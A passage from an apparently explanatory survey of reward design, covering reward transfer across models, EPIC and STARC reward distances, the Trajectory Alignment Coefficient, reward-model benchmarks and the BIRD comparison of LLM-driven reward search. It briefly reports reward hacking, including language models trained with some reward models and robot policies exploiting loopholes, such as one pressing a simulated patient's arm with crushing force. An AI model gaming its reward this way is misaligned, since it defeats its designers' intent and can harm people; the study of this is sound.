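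The reward from an adaptive search did carry over to the new puzzle, where agents learned better with it than with the task's own reward alone, a bonus for novelty or the winner of a random search. But they solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents given a hand-designed reward that counted only the puzzle's keys and locked doors solved it in all 20.

The search scores themselves were less reliable. When Metoyer retrained agents with new random seeds, the scores of all three finalists from the adaptive search fell by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of the three finalists from the random search rose. The scores probably fell because a search picks some candidates that were lucky in their trial runs. This is overfitting to the random numbers used in those runs, and designers who keep the best of several training runs risk it too.

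The winning reward then failed when the environment changed slightly. Metoyer retrained agents on one of the original puzzles with an extra action that reset the internal needs on which the reward was based and earned the agent a reward for doing so. The average success rate over training fell from 83 to 14 percent, lower than with no added reward. Techniques for designing rewards also seem to transfer poorly, since most of those tested in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) showed no clear benefit across new tasks and methods.

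### From one language model to another

For language models, a new setup usually means a new base model, the model that training starts from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the best reward model can differ between two base models, even if both start out equally good.

The reason is that training learns from differences between the answers a model actually writes. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one kind of answer and 0 to all others. A language model that writes such answers one time in five sees rewards with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. One that writes them once in a million sees a variance of about 0.000001, because nearly everything it writes gets 0. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as

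1 / (variance)^(1/3)

With everything else equal, that minimum is about 54 times longer for the second model. If the reward model instead favored a different good answer, one that the second model often writes and the first hardly ever does, the first model would have the longer minimum.

The proof that the best reward model depends on the language model uses simplified language models with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The team therefore also trained real language models, from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, with four public reward models, and found that the best reward model varied with the language model. This supports the theory, but the language models were small and another reward model judged the answers in place of people, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is for people using the product.

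In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tasks. Most decent reward models led to similar scores. Scores dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model, even if it did very well on accuracy tests. They also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different collection of prompts.

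Their advice is to "take the recipe" for a good reward model, meaning its data and training procedure, and apply it to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. More generally, the method used to build a reward may carry over to a new setup even when the resulting numbers don't.

Some rewards depend by design on the model being trained. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer, so the reward is accurate only when that answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares four models trained this way on the same mathematics problems. In the Qwen family, the reward stayed more than 80 percent accurate for a model that had already learned from worked examples, but its accuracy fell to almost nothing within 200 steps for a base model. Both Llama models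 collapsed, at different speeds. A designer therefore can't judge this reward without knowing which model it will train.

A reward can also help different models learn their training problems without helping them all equally on new ones. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports that, with one simple setup, OLMo learned its training problems much as Llama and Qwen did, but did not improve on new problems the way they did. Random rewards are an extreme case, since they have improved some models but not others.

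The best contrary evidence comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), in which researchers moved their prompts, rewards and settings unchanged from a Qwen model to a Llama model and found the same main pattern. On problems with checkable answers, verifiers and reward models again gave broadly similar results, though the gains were smaller. On open-ended requests, only the reward models helped much. On one test of such requests, the Llama model's score rose from 20.8 percent to about 23 percent with a verifier and to 30 to 35 percent with a reward model.

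These findings can be reconciled. A verifier and a reward model measure different things, and it isn't surprising that a model trained to please a judge writes more pleasing answers, whichever family it comes from. The 107 rewards on the grid nearly all aimed at the same behavior but differed in their numbers, and their ranking changed with almost every change of algorithm. A designer who borrows a reward can therefore trust its choice of what to measure more than its weights. This is still a conjecture for large models, because none of these studies ranks many versions of one reward across several large models. On the grid, training one agent with a neural network took between 3 and 11 minutes.

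## Can a reward be judged before training?

Training an agent on the Hungry Thirsty grid takes minutes, so researchers could try thousands of rewards there, but training a GT Sophy agent takes about ten days. If designers can judge a reward only by training on it, they must rely on trial and error, however carefully they state their aims first. Any more systematic method has to find at least some faults before training. Knox and colleagues' checks look for particular faults, and most give a pass or fail. Other researchers have looked for a number that measures how good a reward is.

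### Why training is a poor test

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a reward by training an agent on it can mislead, even when training takes little compute. A good reward can look bad because the algorithm failed to maximize it, and a bad reward can look good. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent maximizing the same reward goes to C, the person's last choice.

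EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares reward functions directly. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing which policies are best, so EPIC ignores both kinds of change.

### How EPIC works

The first step removes shaping. For an action a that leads from state s to state s′, the corrected reward is

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

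Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, over randomly chosen actions and next states, and M is the average of m(s) over all starting states. A potential that raises the reward for entering a state also lowers the reward for leaving it, and the correction makes the two effects cancel.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the corrected rewards over a set of transitions, which are single moves from one state to another. The distance is

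√((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 if the corrected rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

Suppose an agent has two states, a start and a goal, and at each step can stay where it is or move to the other. It earns 1 for every step that ends at the goal, with no discounting. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving to the goal and a penalty of 3 for moving back. Another adds only the bonus.

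| Move | Original | Bonus and charge | Bonus only | Original, or bonus and charge, corrected | Bonus only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Start to goal | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Goal to start | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stay at goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Before the correction, the original reward and the version with a penalty have a correlation of 0.8. Afterwards they are identical, so their distance is 0. The version without a penalty has a correlation of 0.55 with the original, which gives a distance of 0.47. This distance correctly indicates a problem, because without the penalty, going back and forth earns an average of 2 per step, while staying at the goal earns 1.

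EPIC can also distinguish between rewards that training cannot tell apart. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. The same route is best under both rewards as long as every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, a safer route is best under one of them. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

In a test on a simulated maze, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicted the results of training well. Two rewards learned from ratings and comparisons had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. The distances also predicted which rewards would work after the researchers moved the maze's wall. In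 a simpler environment, a rough estimate of EPIC took 17 seconds to compute.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm a wrong reward can do. If agents follow the best policy for reward B instead of the best policy for reward A, their loss in return under A is at most

16K × (size of A's rewards) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is at least 1 and grows if the chosen transitions underrepresent those that the two policies would produce. This limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. Even with K = 1, the limit already reaches 200 at a distance of 0.125.

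The choice of transitions also matters in practice. The researchers built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when measured on an expert's moves, which never went near that spot. On random moves the distance was 0.017, lower than for either of the good learned rewards. The fault showed up only on a mixture of expert and random moves, where the distance was 0.40. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.

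Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC measures the possible loss relative to the size of the rewards, not the gap between the best and worst policies in the environment. If that gap is small, a loss that looks small next to the rewards may cover all of it. Their own family of measures takes the environment into account. It removes shaping, as well as harmless differences in how reward is divided among an action's possible results when the average is the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, rewards of 0 and 2 for the two results are equivalent to 1 and 1. It then rescales the rewards and measures the distance between them.

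A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small, so in theory there is little left to improve. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. DARD, a 2022 refinement of EPIC, accounts for how the environment responds to actions but gives no bound on the loss.

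Estimating the distance is harder in a continuous environment. On a simulated robot arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The researchers' five rewards were still in the expected order, so such estimates can help a designer rank candidates, though they can't show that the best candidate is right.

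### The need for a correct reward

The biggest weakness of EPIC and its successors is that they measure the distance to a correct reward, and the designer is still looking for that reward. They are most useful to researchers who test methods of inferring rewards on benchmarks where the true reward is known. A designer who already has a sound reward can also use them to check that added hints have not changed it. EPIC distance has been less useful for guiding automatic search, where one comparison found that it did not predict the rewards' scores.

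Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial solution. If several methods or data sets produce rewards that are close together, those rewards are more likely to be right. This helps only if the methods make different mistakes. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested ranked crashing above staying parked, so agreement among driving rewards would have been poor evidence of safety.

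### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Muslimani and colleagues replace the correct reward with a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires someone who knows the task, but not necessarily reinforcement learning, to rank a set of trajectories. The designer computes the return of each trajectory and checks, pair by pair, whether the returns put them in the same order as the person did. The score is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, called tau-b, that allows for ties:

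(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Like the ordinary version, the score runs from −1 to 1. With one agreement, one disagreement and no ties, the score is (1 − 1)/√(2 × 2) = 0. The filter in Ma and colleagues' Gran Turismo system uses a simpler version that does not account for ties.

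Knox's driving example applies this to risk. The reward ranks a completed trip first, then a car that crashes on one trip in ten, then a parked car, and a certain crash last. Most people would put the parked car second. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

That score is fairly high for a reward that would produce a dangerous car. The coefficient counts every pair equally, whether the mistake concerns a crash or a slightly rough ride, so a designer should check which pairs are ranked wrongly as well as the overall score.

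In a task without a fixed end, potential-based shaping does not affect the score as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair, because the potential of the starting state stays in the return.

People can rank only a few trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely scores from a small sample match those from a large one. They scored 54 rewards for the Hungry Thirsty grid against 1,200 trajectories and then against smaller sets, drawn from agents at different stages of training so that the behavior varied. Scores from 12 trajectories, which form 66 pairs, had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the scores from all 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the average was 0.93.

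### Whether the score helps designers

Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the grid. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained the better policy 65 percent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93 percent of the time, which the researchers report as a 41 percent relative improvement. A plot of the rankings raised this only to 95 percent. The researchers also report that the coefficient reduced perceived workload by a factor of 1.5, and that 82 percent of participants preferred having it to seeing the rewards alone.

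These effects are large, but they come from a very small sample and a single grid. The test also favored the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that decided which reward was better, so it contained no human error. And in 11 of the 12 pairs listed, agents trained with one reward ate for fewer than two of 200 steps on average, while agents trained with the other ate for about 30 to 50. The study therefore shows that designers struggle to spot even a very bad reward by reading it, and that a correct ranking helps. Choosing between two decent rewards could be much harder.

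*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, more demanding study, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips. All the participants could see the return of each clip, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

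The difference was barely statistically significant. The average of 20 percent had a standard error of 20 points, which with five people means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful reward in that group would have changed the result considerably.

Participants reported 30 percent less workload with the coefficient, but they revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. This is still trial and error, but no agent had to train between revisions, which may be the main benefit for designers whose training runs take days. The researchers also turned the coefficient into a training objective, so an algorithm can fit the reward to people's choices without a designer adjusting the weights.

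### Accuracy tests for reward models

Reward models for language models present the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can read a network's weights and tell which answers it will score highly. The usual test is accuracy, or how often the model scores a better answer above a worse one. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, uses 1,865 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The best model in their 2025 results averaged 84 percent, but only 66 percent on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

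Some prompts in the benchmark have more than one right answer. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would teach an arbitrary habit. Ordinary accuracy doesn't detect such a preference, so the benchmark also checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of a reward model's performance in one use, best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers.

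For reinforcement learning, the benchmark could identify poor reward models but could hardly distinguish among decent ones from the right model family, which scored from about 50 to 68. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicted training results better than two earlier personalized benchmarks, but the rank correlation was still only 0.37. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models were about equally good at picking answers, but two of them soon led to reward hacking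 when used to train a language model.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues explain part of this gap. In best-of-N sampling only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In training, the distances between scores matter too. In the simplified language models of their proof, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to

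probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model writes answers A, B and C equally often, and their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which ranks all three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100 percent. A second scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which puts C above B, so its accuracy is 67 percent. The average reward is 0.5 in both cases. Training with the first model pushes A up with a strength of 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.0033. With the second, the strength is 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167, which is 50 times as large. Even allowing for the second model's mistake, the true quality of the answers rises 25 times as fast at the start of training.

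Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem if these were the only possible answers. But the first model may already use the rest of its range for answers that this language model almost never writes, for example by giving 0 to gibberish and 1 to a brilliant proof. Its scores would then vary widely on a benchmark but hardly at all in training. Algorithms that rescale the scores within each group of answers probably reduce the effect, though they also magnify any noise in the scores.

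Razin and colleagues tested the argument on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of people's true preferences. They put all the rewards on a common scale, then measured how much each varied across the language model's own answers.

| Reward used in training | Variance on the model's own answers | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
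|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfectly accurate, with scores pushed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with the lowest variance improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones. One imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. Across the six rewards other than the true one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and a combined measure of accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

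The negative figure for accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a reward built to be accurate and slow. Six rewards are also too few to establish a general formula. High variance does not make up for poor accuracy, either. In the team's experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was often wrong. With longer training, improvement under the imperfect reward models leveled off sooner, and true quality could fall.

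In a follow-up from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the accuracy test to discount mistakes that should have little effect on training. For instance, if a language model's answers score 0.5 on average and the reward model gives a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.3, the order is wrong, but training will generally make the bad answer less likely anyway. The adjusted test usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but it was still a weak predictor. Its rank correlation with true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

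### Wrong orderings, unseen behavior and ease of learning

Measures of agreement are best at catching a wrong ordering. One easy comparison, between a crash and a parked car, would have exposed most of the driving rewards in the audit. Choosing the right trajectories to compare is harder. If OpenAI's researchers had ranked only ordinary laps of CoastRunners, the game's score might have agreed with their ranking perfectly, because nobody would have thought to include a boat circling in a lagoon. Mirage went undetected in the same way. A designer can reduce this risk by including trajectories from random, half-trained and deliberately bad policies, but there is no clear point at which to stop looking for loopholes.

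EPIC, STARC and the coefficient do not measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward, because they ignore shaping by design. Gleave and colleagues' examples include a sparse reward and a dense one that differ only by shaping and scale. The distance between them is exactly 0, which is correct because both express the same goal, but an untrained agent might learn quickly from the dense reward and hardly ever encounter the sparse one. A designer who relied on these measures alone would have no reason to prefer the dense version.

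The reward variance described by Razin and colleagues partly fills this gap. A team can estimate it before training by having the language model write some answers and scoring them. The estimate applies only to the model at that point, because training changes which answers the model writes, and this can change both the variance and the reward's accuracy on its answers.

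## A controlled comparison of reward design methods

EPIC, the alignment coefficient and reward variance are ways to evaluate a reward that somebody has already written. Published results are a poor guide for a designer choosing a method to write one. Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and the Gran Turismo system were tested with different tasks, language models and numbers of training runs, so a designer can't tell whether one method is better or just had an easier test. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods under matched conditions.

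### Fourteen methods in one loop

BIRD divides each round of a search into four steps: generate, train, evaluate and select. It represents a method as a list of settings for these steps, such as how many rewards to write per round and whether a new policy starts from scratch. The researchers expressed 14 published methods in this form and compared six of them, all of which use a language model to write the rewards.

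Eureka is guided by numbers and the Reward Design Agent by video, as described earlier. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines good ones within each. RF-Agent arranges every reward it has tried in a tree and chooses which branch to extend. R* moves terms from one reward into another and refits their numerical values. CARD writes only one reward per round, and skips training on it if it doesn't score stored successes above stored failures.

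The 21 tasks come from four benchmarks. Ten are from Meta-World, in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. Five use simple simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Four are from *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot feeds, scratches or otherwise helps a simulated person. The last two, walking and crawling, are from *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

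Every method except CARD generated eight rewards in each of five rounds, and so trained 40 policies per search. All methods used the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times, running about 1,500 searches in total.

The comparison used a modest learning algorithm for the Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks, because a stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. The weaker algorithm makes differences between rewards easier to see, but a team with a better one should expect smaller differences. In Sorg and colleagues' simulation of a bird, a specially designed reward likewise stopped helping once the bird could plan far enough ahead.

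Equal budgets can also favor some methods over others. The comparison gave Eureka, REvolve and R* eight rewards per round instead of their usual 16, and gave the Reward Design Agent eight instead of its usual four. Lee and colleagues had found that their Reward Design Agent improves with more candidates, so the equal budget probably improved its results and worsened those of some rivals.

### The ranking

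The researchers ranked the methods with the Bradley–Terry formula, which here scores each method by how often it beats the others. Two methods they had assembled themselves, ERA-S and ERA-U, came first and second. ERA-S selects rewards by the trained policy's return under the reference reward or, on Meta-World, by the benchmark's own success test. ERA-U has access to neither and relies on a model that analyzes video of the policy.

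Every method reached the maximum on one MuJoCo task, balancing a pole. On the other 20, first places went as follows:

| Method | What guides the search | Tasks on which it had the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| ERA-S | Reference reward or success test | 9 |
| ERA-U | Video | 3 |
| Reward Design Agent | Video | 2 |
| REvolve | Reference reward or success test | 2 |
| RF-Agent | Reference reward or success test | 2 |
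| Eureka | Reference reward or success test | 1 |
| R* | Reference reward or success test | 0 |
| CARD | Check on stored trajectories | 0 |

ERA-S and ERA-U tied on the remaining task, humanoid walking. If eight equally good methods competed on 20 tasks, each would win two or three on average. Nine wins is far more than luck would explain, but the published methods' counts are little evidence that any one of them is better than another.

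Most differences between the published methods were small, partly because these methods scored close to the maximum on six of the ten Meta-World tasks. CARD did worse than the others, though by less than the researchers had expected, and it trained only a tenth as many policies. A team with a slow simulator might reasonably accept the lower score.

### Which design choices helped

A ranking of whole methods doesn't show which parts work, so the researchers tested 30 design choices one at a time, switching each on in Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks, six from Meta-World and three from MuJoCo, with five runs per combination.

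To put tasks with different units on one scale, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods' scores on that task. For example, if those scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a choice raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6, the effect is 0.5. They then averaged the effects over tasks, computed a 95 percent confidence interval from the variation between tasks, and found that four choices clearly helped.

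The first was to keep the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward. Training pauses at up to 20 points to evaluate the policy, and by default BIRD keeps the last version. Suppose a policy's return climbs to 900 and then falls to 400 because the algorithm becomes unstable. Judging the final policy would attribute the algorithm's failure to the reward. Eureka, RF-Agent and R* avoid this by using the highest score reached during training, but this requires the reference reward or a success test. Using the peak of the candidate's own return requires neither. But if the reward has a loophole, the checkpoint with the highest return may be the one that exploits it best.

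Summarized feedback also helped. It gives the language model that writes the next reward a short account of how the last policies did instead of the full results. A four-turn history, which lets the model see the last four turns of the exchange when it revises a reward, helped too. A separate option to include the dialogue history showed no clear benefit, so more memory isn't automatically better.

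The fourth choice was to select rewards by task success. This is the least surprising choice, because the final score on the six Meta-World tasks is also a success rate. A search that selects rewards by the measure used for the final score has an advantage over one that uses a different measure.

With 30 choices and 95 percent intervals, we should expect about one to look helpful by chance, so most of the four benefits are probably real. The other 26 choices are harder to interpret, because an interval based on nine tasks is wide and a large benefit on one kind of task can disappear in the average. Still, many choices that sound sensible showed no clear benefit, including giving the model tips on reward engineering, showing it the environment's source code, splitting the task into subtasks and reporting how each term of the reward behaved. Eureka had found the last of these important on its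 own tasks.

The researchers' own ideas did no better, and of the five choices they introduced, only the checkpoint rule was among the four that helped. They had also expected a search to benefit from writing many rewards at first and fewer later. But the average success rates for a schedule of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 rewards and for its reverse differed by 0.01, and both were within 0.03 of every schedule with the same number of rewards in each round. Splitting a budget of 16 rewards into several rounds, so that the model could learn from the results, made no visible difference on seven of ten tasks but helped on the other three, where success was not already easy.

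### The search that produced ERA

The researchers built ERA-U by searching over methods. They started from the Reward Design Agent, changed one setting or a few related ones at a time, and tested 24 configurations in four waves. During each search, the method could use only the video judge. The researchers then compared configurations by success rate on the four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not already mastered. Some of the results, relative to the Reward Design Agent, were:

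| Change | Difference in success rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| ERA-U, the final version | +0.21 | +0.11 to +0.32 |
| Combine new rewards with the best earlier ones | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.28 |
| Check rewards against demonstrations, and stop poor training runs early | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.23 |
| Write down the idea behind a reward before the code | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| Use two rounds only | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
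| Give the model different personas | −0.17 | −0.31 to −0.01 |

The demonstration check shows how easily such a search can mislead. It tested whether a candidate reward would score an expert higher than a random policy. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, but the first configuration that used it still looked 0.13 better over three repeats. The gain vanished under a gentler rule for stopping early, and removing the check from that version changed nothing. The check also gave the language model the expert's rewards, which could have helped a little, but the early gain was probably luck.

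It is also hard to say what made ERA-U better than the previous configuration, which scored only 0.01 above the Reward Design Agent, because the last step simultaneously added the checkpoint rule, turned off early stopping and raised the number of training runs to 40. The separate test of 30 choices suggests that the checkpoint rule contributed to the improvement.

Picking the best of 24 noisy results exaggerates the winner's lead, as Metoyer saw when retraining on searched rewards. To guard against this, the researchers recomputed the ranking without the four tasks used in the search, and again without all seven tasks used during development. ERA-S and ERA-U still came first and second, which is good evidence that the improvement extends to other robot tasks.

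The BIRD researchers conclude that the benefits of many design choices depend heavily on the setting, and that designers of these methods should rely more on systematic experiments and less on intuition. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. The second needs some qualification because the researchers' own search was partly manual. They chose which configuration to build on "by judgment rather than by a fixed rule", because the leading ones were too close to separate. They also never varied the main language model. Liu and colleagues had found that replacing the model mattered more than removing any part of their method, so a different model might favor different choices.

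### Better policies from rewards no closer to the reference

If search works by correcting mistakes in a reward, one might expect the reward to move toward the expert-written reference reward. The researchers tested this for Eureka, the Reward Design Agent, CARD and the Gran Turismo system. They measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference, using moves made by a competent policy.

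On Meta-World, the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the language model's first attempt was already roughly right. It may have seen these public benchmarks in training, which would help. Further rounds did not bring the rewards closer. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer.

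Distance didn't predict success either. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. A benchmark's dense reward is one designer's attempt to help an agent learn, and other rewards can also be correct. EPIC also ignores potential-based shaping, so the distance wouldn't change if a search made a reward easier to learn from by improving its shaping. And distances measured on competent moves can miss faults elsewhere, as Gleave and colleagues showed with Mirage. The result is a good reason not to judge a reward by its similarity to a reference, though it doesn't show that the searched rewards express the task better.

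### What people saw in the videos

All of these results depend on the benchmark scores. To check them, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated from 1 to 5 how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural the behavior looked, meaning how closely it matched their expectations of how to do the task. The completion ratings compare with the scores as follows, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

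| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Meta-World, the scores mostly matched the raters' judgments, since a viewer can see whether, for example, a drawer is open. On the humanoid tasks, they hardly matched. Nine learned policies scored above 75 percent on the reference reward, and all nine looked unnatural. Policies earn that reward for posture, a forward speed near 1 meter per second and low effort, but it has no term for how the legs should move. The robots moved forward in ways that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

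Two years earlier, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues had already reported in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (2024) that HumanoidBench's rewards produce unrealistic behavior. Their planner picks actions by looking ahead, without any training, so the problem can't be a quirk of reinforcement learning. In a pushing task, the robot threw itself into postures it could not recover from, because only the box's arrival mattered. In a two-second walking test, the robot scored fairly well under the benchmark's reward, but its reward fell almost to zero when they let the simulation continue.

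The worst case in the BIRD study was an assistive policy that pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. For scratching an itch, Hinckeldey and colleagues set a target of 3 newtons, a thousandth of that. Their reward multiplies the credit for scratching by

(f/f*) × exp(−f/f*)

where f is the force and f* is the target. The factor is 0 without contact, peaks at 0.37 when the force is right and is practically 0 again at 3 kilonewtons. Crushing the arm therefore earns the same scratching credit as not touching it. Their reward for wiping the arm with a sponge is more lenient still, as it pays the same for any force above zero. Neither formula makes injury worse than doing nothing, which is the mistake Knox and colleagues found in rewards for driving.

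The human ratings also have weaknesses. Both raters were co-authors of the study, and they overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion but 0.54 for naturalness, so even two colleagues often disagreed about what looks natural. On Assistax, the raters were probably less accurate than the score because they often could not see whether the tool was touching its target. Viewers also find it hard to judge speed, which several of the MuJoCo scores measure.

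### What a reward should be measured against

Lee and colleagues argue that behavior should be measured against the instruction, including what it implies about how to do the task. In their package-pushing task, the humanoid succeeded every time within the first two rounds, but it pushed the box with its torso, and its alignment score was only 0.30. A search guided by success would have had nothing left to improve, but their search was guided by video, and later rounds raised the alignment score to 0.68.

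There are still strong arguments for using a task score. It takes very little computation, gives the same answer every time and doesn't depend on who is judging. Someone who wants a robot to open a door may not care whether its arm moves elegantly, and a gait that looks odd to humans might suit a robot with different joints. Of the 75 clips that the BIRD raters considered nearly or fully complete, only 11 looked clearly unnatural. For simple tasks with a physical result, success is probably a good enough measure.

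Scores based on video can also be wrong. For high-scoring policies, BIRD's video model differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, almost twice as much as the human raters did. It was least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, which could limit how much improvement a search like ERA-U can achieve. At one point, the model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and a person had to notice the problem. The researchers also found errors in the task descriptions, which both the reward writer and the judge relied on.

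Neither a success test nor a viewer's judgment would be enough to evaluate the robot pressing on the patient's arm, because the test can leave out excess force and the viewer can't see it. A simulator can measure force exactly, but someone has to think of limiting it. Assistax provides a way to do so through optional rewards for preferences, with a default range of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to walking in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*. They test real robots on how well they follow commands, recover from disturbances and save energy. These measures capture much of what is wrong with a lurching gait without anyone having to judge whether it looks natural.

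Designers should therefore judge rewards for robots near people on several separate measures: whether the task succeeded, whether physical quantities such as force stayed within limits, and whether people who watch the result notice a problem nobody had listed. Combining these measures into one score would again require weights. A designer can avoid some of this weighting by treating the limits as conditions a policy must meet, as Ma and colleagues did with collisions and time off the track in Gran Turismo.

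### Whether benchmarks make reward design scientific

A benchmark like BIRD lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Its designers expected a tapered schedule to help, tested it against its reverse and reported no difference. They also checked their winners on tasks they had not used for tuning and published the code so others can repeat the comparison. Shared experiments also remove irrelevant differences. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) argues this for reinforcement learning in general, noting that implementation details can significantly change results. None of this was possible when each team reported success with its own method on its own tasks.

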